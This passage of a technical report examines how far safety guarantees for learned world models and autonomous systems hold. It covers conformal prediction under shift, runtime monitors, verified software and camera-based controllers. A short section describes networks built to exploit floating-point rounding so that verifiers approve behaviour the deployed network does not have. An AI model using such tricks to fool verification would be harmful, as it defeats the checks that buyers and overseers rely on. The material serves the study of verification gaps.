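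This approach restores a guarantee for each new prediction, which again holds on average. It also allows for changes in the dynamics, as long as the total shift stays within the limit. The weak point is the limit. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate a plausible one from the calibration data, but they call it "still heuristic". If the new policy leads to errors larger than any possible under the old one, the divergence is infinite and no limit is large enough.

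When other people or vehicles react to the system, each change of policy also changes their behaviour. The developers then need a margin to choose a policy, but they can't calculate the margin until they have a policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) therefore changes the policy in stages. At each stage, the planner takes the last calibrated margin and adds a bound on how much the next change could increase the errors. The guarantee carries over from one policy to the next if that bound is right.

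A different method suits gradual change. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) give each calibration case a weight fixed in advance, usually lower for older cases. Their theorem bounds the loss of coverage without assuming anything about the data. If the cases are independent, the loss is at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distances between each calibration case's distribution and the new case's distribution.

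Suppose each case counts 1% less than the one after it. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation per case, the method loses at most 2 percentage points of coverage. After a sudden change, such as a new policy, the loss is at most 0.99^k, where k is the number of cases recorded since the change. This bound is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300. The theorem therefore guarantees almost no coverage on the first day of a new policy.

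In a test on Australian electricity data with a 90% coverage target, the weights raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. The theorem guarantees coverage at a level below the target, but nobody can calculate that level without knowing how fast the distribution is changing. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case doesn't resemble the old ones at all.

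### Correcting the margin after each mistake

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the distribution change in any way at all. After each prediction, the system checks whether the outcome fell inside its prediction set and adjusts the miss rate it aims for:

new rate = current rate + γ × (α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the rate by 0.0045, which makes the next set wider. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

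The rate can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the set includes every possible outcome and the system can't miss, while above 1 the set is empty and the system must miss. With these settings, the average miss rate over T predictions therefore differs from 10% by at most 181/T. After 1,000 predictions it could still be as high as 28%, and it is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,100.

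Adaptive conformal inference works under any policy, even one that a planner keeps changing. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock-market volatility. It stayed close to its target coverage, while a fixed method failed for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

But the guarantee now holds only as a long-run average, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also describes as weaker. It would hold for a system that gave useless, infinitely wide sets nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time, or for a shuttle that was right all summer and made all its mistakes in the first week of frost. The system also has to observe every outcome, and it becomes more cautious only after a miss. That is acceptable for predicting share prices, but a miss by a shuttle may cause a collision.

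### Limiting what the agent may do

When an agent chooses its own actions, the probability of each action can be known exactly. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, use these probabilities to restore coverage when each choice depends on earlier results. They prove that conformal prediction can work for any joint distribution of the data that has a probability density. Their method weights the data points by comparing how probable the data would be in each possible order.

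In general, this requires knowing the whole distribution and checking every possible order of the cases, and 100 cases have about 10^158 orders. If the relationship between actions and outcomes doesn't change, the unknown part of the distribution cancels and only the agent's own choice probabilities remain. The calculation still grows quickly with each round, so Prinster and colleagues approximate it by using only the last few rounds.

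In simulated protein design, the approximation kept coverage above the target for ten rounds with a lookback of three or four rounds, while simpler methods fell below the target. But some of its prediction sets were infinitely wide because the agent had moved too far from its earlier choices. Limiting how aggressively the agent chose kept the sets finite. The paper describes an underlying conflict between control, which involves change, and statistics, which requires consistency.

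These sets are valid for a policy the developers have already chosen. If they use the sets to choose the policy, they will tend to pick one whose risk the data happen to understate, and the guarantee no longer holds. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how far a new one can depart from it. It caps the likelihood ratio between the two, so that no action becomes more than, say, twice as likely as under the safe policy.

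If the old policy breaks a safety rule in 0.5% of situations and the cap stops any action from becoming more than twice as likely, the new policy can break the rule in at most 1%. Prinster and colleagues use data from the safe policy to find the highest cap that keeps the risk at or below a chosen level. They prove that the guarantee still holds after this search if the calibration procedure is stable enough. The agent then applies the cap by proposing actions and rejecting some of them at random.

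This restores a guarantee, which now applies to the rate of rule violations instead of the model's prediction error. It requires a safe policy to start from and an environment that stays the same. It also rules out most of what a planner is meant to do. Under a cap of two, the shuttle could brake hard at no more than 20% of stops, and it could not try any action that the old policy never took.

### Watching for broken exchangeability

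If developers can't establish in advance that the cases will stay exchangeable, they can test the assumption while the system runs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that treats the test as a series of bets. The monitor bets on how each new error will rank among the earlier ones. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely and no betting strategy makes money on average. A gambler who starts with £1 and bets at fair odds then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching £100. The monitor raises an alarm if its imaginary money reaches £100, so the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

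An ordinary test of this kind also raises alarms over harmless changes. In one experiment on medical spending, it raised one when the cases became easier to predict and coverage went up. Prinster and colleagues combine the bets with weighted conformal prediction, so that the monitor first adjusts for a change in the inputs. It raises an alarm if the adjustment fails or if the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. It can therefore check two assumptions behind the repair that Mittal and Gupta used, namely that the weights are right and that the dynamics haven't changed.

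On three datasets where that relationship suddenly changed, the monitor took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the change, with the chance of a false alarm held to 1%. An older method that tracked the miss rate directly took 537 to 803. Even an extreme change can't set off the alarm at once, because each bet multiplies the winnings by at most 1.5, so getting from £1 to £100 takes at least 12 bets.

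The theorem limits false alarms but not missed ones, so a silent monitor doesn't prove that the cases are exchangeable. An alarm warns operators that they can no longer rely on the margin, but it doesn't restore coverage, and the shuttle may already have made a hundred or more stops with that margin.

The monitor's guarantee also had a gap. The first four versions of the paper omitted the assumption that each new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. The central theorem is false without this assumption, and a later version gives a counterexample with three observations. The experiments were unaffected because the assumption holds in their setting.

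## Does a proof about a model hold for the physical system?

The gap in the WATCH theorem was a mathematical mistake, and adding a missing assumption closed it. But a correct proof can still fail to apply to the machine it was meant to describe.

The shuttle's proof shows that the shuttle is safe if certain assumptions hold. On a frozen road they don't hold, so the proof is still valid, but nobody can infer from it whether the shuttle will stop. Proof-checking software can't help, because it doesn't check whether the assumptions are true of the road.

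Contradictory assumptions are worse. Suppose an engineer mistypes the brake delay as at least 0.3 seconds and at most 0.2. No delay satisfies both conditions, so the model contains no case in which the shuttle fails, and a verifier can prove that the shuttle stops within a metre from any speed. Engineers can catch this mistake by having the verifier search for an example that satisfies all the assumptions. This check won't catch assumptions that are consistent but false.

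### Two arguments from the 1980s

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers who assessed the threat thought an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, concluded that proving the station's program correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof compares the program with a specification, which is another formal description based on the same model. If the designers never thought of the moon, it is missing from both, and the proof still succeeds. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

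A specification can also fail to express what its writers want. Smith imagines a program meant to split a number into two factors. The specification requires only two numbers whose product is the input, so a program that answers 1 and 14 when given 14 is provably correct. Anyone who runs the program will notice this mistake. The moon is a harder case because the fault lies in how the model relates to the world, and Smith thought no theory of that relationship existed. A simulation wouldn't have exposed the fault either, since the designers would have built the simulation from the same model.

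In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer made the broader claim that no proof could guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability. He reasoned that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and people can learn how physical processes behave only from experience.

Ten computer scientists protested in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because researchers in the field didn't claim to offer absolute guarantees. Fetzer answered that his target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that pure deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it.

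The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute in his 1989 paper *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He pointed out that all applied mathematics has this gap between the model and the physical system. A theorem about a bridge is really a theorem about a model of the bridge, and Barwise called it the Fallacy of Identification to forget the difference. But he thought models of computers were better than most, because people built the machines and understand them reasonably well.

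Fetzer was right that a proof can't provide certainty about a physical system. We have to observe real systems to learn how often differences between the model and the system cause problems in practice.

### Bugs around verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs with machine-checked proofs. All three keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The researchers read the code and tested it with tools that duplicated network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced other faults that real operating systems allow.

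They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that the developers had verified, despite searching specifically for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Such protocols are notoriously difficult to implement, and mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so finding none is good evidence that the proofs worked.

Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, for instance, but its servers exchanged updates through a protocol that can deliver a message twice. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Verdi removed its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost both. Another Verdi bug crashed a server inside code generated from the verified part. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that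 listed the missing entries ran out of memory. The developers had proved that the function gave the right answer, but not that it would have enough memory to run.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect only once. The program had code to discard duplicate requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, the verifier still accepted the program. In a Chapar example, a test checked a condition that was always true at that point, so it could never fail. The other three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could lead the tools to accept incorrect programs.

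All 16 bugs therefore lay in parts that had been assumed to be correct. Most were in a few hundred lines of code where verified components met unverified ones, so developers can concentrate their testing there. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for this code that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its shim layer.

The study covered a small sample of three research prototypes and left out the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier. Software is also a favourable case because people design and document the components it relies on. For example, anyone can read in the documentation of the network protocol Chapar used that messages may arrive twice. The shuttle's tyres and camera correspond to the shim layer, but there is no complete documentation of how a road can affect them.

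### Rounding in verified neural networks

Neural networks have a gap of this kind even before they are used in the physical world. A verifier might prove that no small change to a photograph of a stop sign makes a network classify it as something else. The verifier usually treats the network as a function of real numbers with unlimited precision, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers to a limited number of digits.

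Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, a computer that adds 1 to 2^53 and then subtracts 2^53 can get 0, because the sum is rounded to 2^53. If it subtracts 2^53 from 2^53 first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Processors that do many sums in parallel may combine them in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same photograph.

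*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding could break properties that two verifiers had approved. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still fail to bound the output of the deployed network. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this, because the verifier would still be analysing a different mathematical object from the deployed network. They also built networks whose behaviour depended on the computer running them, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

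Szász and colleagues designed those networks to deceive. In a network trained in good faith, rounding usually changes the output very little, and the change matters mainly for inputs the network was already close to classifying differently. The result is more worrying for a buyer who verifies a network from a supplier they don't trust. The buyer would have to verify the computation as it will run, for every order of operations the hardware might use, and Szász and colleagues argue that this is much harder. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding errors have a known limit that a proof can include.

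### A learned model in place of the camera

The gap is wider when a controller acts on camera images. To prove where such a controller will steer, a verifier has to know which image the camera will produce in each situation, and no formula gives that. In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replaced the camera with a neural network that turns a physical state, such as the position of a cart and the angle of the pole on it, into a small grey image. They trained it on 10,000 pairs of states and images, penalizing differences between the real and generated images, both in their pixels and in how the controller reacted to them.

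The verifier starts with a set of possible states instead of a single one. It works out all the images the network could generate from those states, then all the actions the controller could take in response, and then all the states that could follow. It repeats this for 20 steps. Many layers of a neural network only multiply, add and shift their inputs, and the verifier can carry a whole set through them exactly. For the other layers and for the equations of motion, it uses sound overapproximations, as in the earlier braking example. If every state in the final set meets the goal, the verifier has proved that the controller succeeds from every state in the first set, provided the camera behaves like the network.

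Geng and colleagues used conformal prediction to deal with that proviso. They ran the controller from random starting states, once with the real images and once with the generated ones, and recorded the largest distance between the two trajectories. They then calibrated a margin that covers this distance with a chosen probability, 95% in the reported comparison, and enlarged the final set of states by that margin. Because the link between model and reality is statistical, the guarantee for the whole system is also statistical, even though the part about the model is a proof.

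Researchers divided the starting states for each task into thousands of small cells. They then counted how many cells the verifier could certify, out of those from which the controller really succeeds.

| Task | Margin | Certified without the margin | Certified with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a hill | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Swing a pendulum to its goal | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |

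The cart loses most because the pole may lean by at most 12 degrees (0.21 radians), and the margin takes up nearly half of that. Geng and colleagues regard this loss as a consequence of rigour rather than a fault in the world model, since small errors grow quickly when a pole is falling.

The 95% is also an average over all the starting states, so it doesn't apply to each certified cell. Up to 5% of starts may exceed the margin, and all of them could be in certified cells. In the cart task, those cells contain at most 13% of the starts if the starts are spread evenly, so more than a third of the starts in certified cells could miss the goal without contradicting the theorem. None did in the tests, but that is evidence from sampling and not part of the guarantee.

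The "real" system in these experiments was a simulator from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of control exercises, so the margin measures the distance between a learned model and another piece of software. The same procedure would work for a physical cart, and it would cover errors in the equations of motion because it compares whole trajectories. However, somebody would have to collect those trajectories under the lighting and wear that the cart will encounter in use.

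A later version of the paper adds a braking task and leaves out the conformal step. Its certificates cover only the system with the generated images, and only measured errors support the claim that these images resemble the real ones. In this report's terms, the link to the real system is now reassurance rather than a guarantee. The later version also measures what makes the calculated sets larger than they need to be. On average, the images and the controller's response to them cause 67% to 78% of the excess, depending on the task, and the equations of motion cause the rest.

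A deterministic world model generates one image for each state, but a camera at the shuttle's crossing will record different images in rain, in low sun, or with mud on the lens, even when the shuttle is in the same place. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) therefore gives the model extra inputs that represent this variation, and the verifier considers a range of values for them. This covers more of the images a camera may record, but the paper acknowledges that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the sensor model is faithful.

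### Checking each step against the model

The methods described so far aim to show before deployment that the model fits the physical system. Developers can also check the fit while the system is running. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, does this so that a proof about the model carries over to the real run.

The method starts with a model that allows a range of behaviour, and a proof that every sequence of allowed steps is safe if it begins in an acceptable state. A runtime monitor then records the state of the real system at short intervals and checks each time whether the model allows a step from the previous state to the new one. If the first state was acceptable and every step so far has passed, the recorded states form one of the sequences that the proof covers, so the system has been safe at every recorded moment.

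This argument requires the model to be right only about the steps the system has actually taken, not about the world in general. The monitor has checked those steps, so the argument can rely on past observations instead of a residual assumption about the future.

Working out whether some run of the model connects two states can be difficult, because the model may contain differential equations and many possible choices. ModelPlex uses a theorem prover in advance to reduce the question to simple inequalities between old and new measurements, and to prove that the model allows any step that satisfies them. The monitor then needs only arithmetic to check each step against the inequalities.

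For the shuttle, a friction coefficient of at least 0.4 means that full braking slows it by at least 3.9 metres per second every second. If the monitor takes a reading every tenth of a second, the speed has to fall by at least 0.39 metres per second between readings once the brakes have engaged. A shuttle moving at 10 metres per second should be down to 9.61 or less by the next reading. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2, it would still be moving at 9.8, and the monitor would raise an alarm after one reading.

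The exchangeability monitor in the previous section needed at least a dozen cases to raise an alarm, since it had to distinguish a real change from bad luck. ModelPlex can react to a single step because it checks for steps the model rules out altogether. It also doesn't need to detect changes in how often allowed steps occur, because the proof covers them in any order and proportion. But the model has to allow a range of decelerations. If it predicted one exact value, almost every real step would violate it and set off the alarm.

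Mitsch and Platzer also derive a monitor that checks each of the controller's commands before the machine carries it out. If the model doesn't allow the command, a safe one replaces it. Developers can then use a neural network as the controller without proving anything about the network, since the monitor stops any command that the proof doesn't cover.

#### What the monitor needs

The monitor compares measurements, so they have to be accurate. Suppose the shuttle measures its speed by counting turns of the wheels. If the wheels lock on ice, the measured speed drops to zero while the shuttle keeps sliding. A monitor that checks only for a minimum deceleration will accept this reading as hard braking. If the engineers also put an upper limit on friction in the model, the monitor will reject the reading, because no road has enough friction to stop a shuttle in a tenth of a second. Mitsch and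 Platzer later extended the method to sensors with a known maximum error, but somebody still has to justify that maximum. A pedestrian whom the camera misses doesn't appear in the measurements.

A monitor also needs a safe fallback to switch to. When the alarm goes off, the system has left the range that its proof covers, so the fallback's safety can't depend on that proof. Emergency braking is a poor fallback for a shuttle on ice because it depends on the same missing friction.

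Finally, the alarm has to come while the harm can still be avoided. The shuttle starts braking 15 metres from the line. By the time the monitor has registered one bad reading, 12 metres are left, and on ice the shuttle needs 24.5 metres to stop. The monitor has detected the false assumption almost as fast as possible, but too late to protect the pedestrian, because the shuttle will still cross the line at about 7 metres per second.

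The town could detect ice earlier by having the shuttle brake hard for a moment 40 metres before every crossing. This would leave the shuttle enough room to stop, though passengers might dislike the braking, and the test would miss a frozen puddle just before the line. Friction sensors along the route would work better, because the town could use their readings to keep the shuttle in the depot, where its safety doesn't depend on friction.

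For some actions, an alarm would come too late. A machine that has made and shipped a dangerous piece of DNA can't take it back when a monitor finds that the model of the DNA's effects was wrong. For such actions, the evidence has to be sufficient beforehand. Smith made a similar point about missiles: people learn how good a model was by acting on it, but only if they can recover from the mistakes.

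### Does a monitor concede that there is no guarantee?

Dalrymple and colleagues' framework includes runtime monitors. The critic who attended its drafting workshop thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be entirely pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. On this view, planning for monitors shows that the framework's advocates don't believe they have one.

The defender's essay, on which the critic was commenting, had already explained that monitors are needed because the guarantees are about a model, and no model represents the world perfectly. A monitor checks for differences between the model and the world, and switches the system to a more cautious policy before they do harm. The essay's example is a table-tennis robot that engineers trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which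 the engineers represented with three imaginary springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, although nobody had proved a limit on its error. A monitor could detect when the real ball moved differently from the simulated one.

The defender is right about conditional guarantees. If the proof has the form "if A, then S", it makes sense to check A, and the critic's argument works only against someone who claims S outright. In ModelPlex, the monitor is part of the theorem. A general anomaly detector, by contrast, may detect many departures from the model, but unless somebody has proved that every unsafe departure triggers it, the absence of an alarm provides only reassurance.

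But the critic has a point about the word "guaranteed". In the same discussion, one researcher who works on the approach compared it to layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the other layers may cover, and admitted that the name doesn't suggest this. With a monitor, the developers can prove only that the system is safe until an alarm, and safe afterwards if the fallback works. A town council that hears "guaranteed safe" will probably take it to mean more than that.

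The first section's bound on the probability of harm shows what a monitor can add. Without one, the bound is the probability of harm if the assumptions hold plus the probability that they fail. With one, a failed assumption leads to harm only if the monitor misses it or the fallback doesn't work in time, so

P(harm) ≤ P(harm given A) + P(A fails and the monitor and fallback don't prevent harm).

Suppose the assumptions have a 1% chance of failing, and the monitor and fallback would prevent harm in nine out of ten of those cases. The second term then falls from 1% to 0.1%. But the nine-in-ten figure requires separate evidence, and on the icy crossing the true figure would be close to zero.

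The defender also described the *black-box simplex architecture*, which uses the check to prevent trouble instead of reacting to it. An advanced controller does the normal driving while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. Before each step, the system predicts whether the cautious controller could still bring the vehicle to safety after that step. If not, the cautious controller takes over immediately. The prediction only has to reach about two steps ahead, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe over a whole trip.

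A shuttle with this design would switch from its advanced controller to its cautious one while it could still stop before the line. Timing the switch requires a value for the friction of the road ahead. If that value is set to 0.4 and the road is icy, the shuttle will switch too late. The engineers don't need to trust the advanced controller, but they still have to choose a friction value and find evidence for it.

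## Do checks without a theorem show whether a model is right?

Engineers can get evidence for a friction value by measuring the road, but no single measurement does the same for a learned model of a whole street. Developers therefore rely mostly on checks that no theorem connects to the model's error. They score how realistic the model's videos look, test whether its code runs, compare its results with real trials, see whether other models agree with it, or ask an expert.

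These checks measure different things. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* sorts evidence about safety into four levels: whether the model predicts correctly, whether a planner using the model chooses well, whether the system then behaves safely, and whether it stays safe through long use and updates. Good results at one level don't imply good results at another. A 2-metre error in the predicted stopping distance makes no difference to a shuttle that brakes 30 metres from the line, but it can put one that brakes 15 metres away onto the crossing. *Towards Safe World Models* calls an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant choice, such as which plan looks safest.

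### Realism scores

The usual realism score for generated video is the Fréchet video distance. A neural network turns each video into a list of numbers, and the score compares the averages and spreads of those numbers between a set of generated videos and a set of real ones. If each video gave only one number, the distance would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A lower distance means the sets look more alike.

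This calculation doesn't record which video belongs to which command. Suppose a model generates perfectly realistic videos but shows a left turn whenever the driver steers right, and vice versa. If the test contains equal numbers of left and right commands, the set of videos is as realistic as it would be with the correct turns, so the score is the same.

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* treats realism as the lowest of five levels that a video model should reach before anyone uses its evaluation of a policy as safety evidence.

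| Level | What developers have to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The videos look coherent | Realism scores, which support no claim about policies |
| 1 | Different commands lead to correspondingly different videos | Tests of whether the video follows the command |
| 2 | Reactions match reality within declared conditions and for a declared time | Measured physical behaviour, and a detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs |
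| 3 | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from the policy's | Records of real failures |
| 4 | Policies that do well in the model do well in reality | A measured correlation between the two |

The researchers tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, using 400 clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. Vista's videos were more realistic, with a Fréchet distance of 151.3 against 159.4 for Epona. To check whether the videos followed commands, they used a separate network that recovers the vehicle's path and manoeuvre from a video. Epona showed the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of clips and Vista in 33%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Epona's average distance from the commanded path stayed within 1.8 metres, half the width of an American lane, for 3.2 seconds, and Vista's for 1.6 seconds.

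Anyone who chose a test environment by its realism would therefore pick the model that responds less well to steering. Two models are too few to show how often this happens, and the comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers generated Epona's videos themselves but scored videos that another team had released for Vista. Both models did badly on commands to start or stop, the ones the shuttle's developers would most want to test.

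A model can also follow commands and still be wrong. On an icy bend, a model that always kept the car on its commanded path would get a perfect score, even though a real car would skid. The researchers didn't make the comparison with measured physics that level 2 requires.

Level 4 rests on a correlation, which is evidence about the policies tested but does not bound the error for the next one. A theorem is more likely to apply at level 2, where developers could use conformal prediction to detect unfamiliar inputs.

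A model with a poor realism score can still be valid for some uses. The shuttle's braking formula, for example, predicts stopping distances without producing any video. Realism matters when the policy under test steers by camera, because such a policy can't respond sensibly to incoherent images.

### Checks of internal consistency

Developers can also test whether a model is well formed. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn written descriptions into formal games, each with players, states, actions and probabilities for what happens next. The researchers had written reference versions of nine simple games, and each language model tried each of these games three times, making 135 attempts.

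An automatic audit checked properties such as whether each game ran, whether its probabilities added up to 1 and whether play could reach its states. Of the 135 games, 134 passed, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The comparison covered only the first three moves and ignored differences in naming and order. For partial matches, Djaffal and colleagues measured what share of the reference a game reproduced and what share of the game matched the reference. The harmonic mean of the two shares, which is 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.366.

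Most mistakes in these games were additions. In one game, the reference has two bid levels and the instructions forbid inventing others. Claude Opus 5 wrote a version with four bid levels and 101 states. This version passed the audit, even though a planner using it would be choosing a strategy for a different game.

The audit is verification in the sense of the first section. A model that fails it must be wrong, because probabilities that add up to 1.2 can't describe any world. Passing shows only that the model describes some world, not necessarily the real one, and a verifier could then prove theorems about all 134 games.

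Djaffal and colleagues also wrote checklists of what each model should include and avoid. All 135 games passed. By Bayes' rule, a check that faithful and unfaithful models pass equally often doesn't change the odds that a model is faithful. They then tested 14 situations where local customs matter, such as the seating at a corporate dinner. Naming the country changed each language model's average checklist score by at most 0.019, but it lowered the structural match for four of the five language models, by up to 0.144. They generated only one model for each combination, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

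The figure of 28 probably understates how many games were usable. Two people can describe the same situation faithfully and still divide it into states differently, which the comparison penalizes. Djaffal and colleagues didn't measure whether planners make worse decisions with the mismatched games.

### Correlation with real trials

A more direct check is to run policies inside the world model and compare their success rates with those in real trials. *WorldGym* did this for three robot policies on 17 tasks, with ten trials per task. The policies succeeded in 18.5%, 20.0% and 70.6% of real trials, and in 15.5%, 23.8% and 67.4% of simulated trials. The average gap was 3.3 percentage points, and the policies ranked in the same order. Across individual tasks, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.78.

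The matching order is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the real trials don't establish which of the two weaker policies is better. Those policies differ by 1.5 points over 170 real trials each, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 4 points. The model did correctly predict that the third policy is far better than both.

Newer models have reached higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 for eight policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six. In the second paper, the model received the whole sequence of actions from each session, so the policies never had to react to the model's mistakes. The correlation also depends heavily on the choice of world model. *BWM* (2026) used six models to evaluate the same five policies and reports correlations from 0.483 to 0.986, measured against another simulator rather than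 reality.

#### Why a good ranking can come with wrong failure rates

For simulated success rates x and real success rates y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, Pearson's correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Subtracting the averages removes any constant error, and dividing by the spreads removes any constant factor. A coefficient of 1 therefore means only that the points lie on a rising straight line; x need not equal y. Suppose three versions of the shuttle's software overrun the line at 1, 2 and 4 of every 1,000 crossings, and the world model predicts overruns at 1, 2 and 4 of every million crossings. The correlation is perfect even though the predicted failure rates are a thousand times too low.

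*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an early version of the WorldGym research, tested a robot policy with three levels of random noise added. In a conventional simulator, used as the reference, the noisy versions succeeded in 9%, 6% and 0% of trials. In the world model they succeeded in 50%, 28% and 12%. The world model ranked the three versions correctly, and the correlation between the two sets of success rates works out at 0.96. But anyone who relied on the world model would expect the best version to fail half the time, when it failed 91% of the time in the simulator.

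By contrast, the model underestimated the original policy, which had no noise and had supplied some of the model's training data. Averaged equally over four sets of tasks, its predicted success rate was about 42% and the reference rate was about 67%. The model rated the least noisy version slightly above the original, 50% to 42%. That difference is within sampling error, but in the reference simulator the original succeeded about seven times as often as the least noisy version. The model ranked the noisy versions correctly relative to each other, but not relative to the original.

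Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the model is more likely to predict false successes when actions are unfamiliar. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot policy. The model ranked the versions well but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. Underestimating success is the safer mistake, though the noisy policies show that a model's errors can change direction when the actions become unfamiliar.

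Some of the error may come from the judge, which in most of these tests is a language model that decides from the generated video whether the robot succeeded. Quevedo and colleagues found that their judge recognized only 81% of successes in one set of real robot videos. If it missed the same share everywhere and made no other mistakes, every success rate would be about a fifth too low and the ranking wouldn't change. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which reuses the WorldGym tasks, asks its judge about each run three times, which reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones.

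Researchers can measure the level separately. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates surgical robots, reports the average difference between simulated and real success rates alongside the correlation. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so it is only −0.8 points for the three WorldGym policies, although each prediction was off by 3 to 4 points.

Developers could get a conditional guarantee from such data by treating each policy as a calibration case. The largest gap in WorldGym was 3.8 points. If a fourth policy were exchangeable with the first three, the ranking argument behind conformal prediction would give a probability of at least 3/4 that its gap is no larger than 3.8 points. Raising that probability to 99% would take 99 policies. A policy that developers trained inside the world model wouldn't be exchangeable with the others, since it might have learned to exploit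 the model's errors.

#### Scores for planned paths

Autonomous-driving researchers often use open-loop evaluation, which takes even less work. They score a planned path against recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the car. In closed-loop evaluation, the system drives step by step and the surroundings respond.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gathered published results for 15 driving systems, eight of which had complete open-loop and closed-loop scores. These eight ranked in much the same order on a combined open-loop score as on the closed-loop score, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The traditional open-loop measure, a system's distance from a recorded path, had a correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score across seven systems. A negative correlation is expected because smaller distances are better, but chance could easily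 produce one of that size.

Among the parts of the combined score, progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, and avoiding collisions only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which left little variation to correlate. The closed-loop score also rewards finishing the route, so it isn't a pure measure of safety. Under one version of its rules, two penalties for slow driving reduce the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does, multiplying it by 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) rather than 0.5. For these reasons, the lower correlation doesn't show that collision tests are a poor guide to safety.

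The system with the best collision score came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also write that the rules for these eight systems count slow driving separately.

Eight systems is also a very small sample. If it were random, a standard approximation would put the true correlation between about 0.5 and 0.98 for the combined score, and between about −0.4 and 0.9 for collisions. The closed-loop tests took place in a simulator, so even a perfect correlation would not show how the cars behave on a road.

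### Agreement between models

If several models predict the same outcome, it's natural to trust the prediction more. Developers often train several copies of a network from different random starting points, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* lists this as a heuristic. Simple algebra shows what it can and can't establish. For predictions p with average p̄ and a true value y,

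average of (p − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + average of (p − p̄)².

The last term measures disagreement, and developers can calculate it without knowing y. The term before it is the error the models share, which developers can't calculate.

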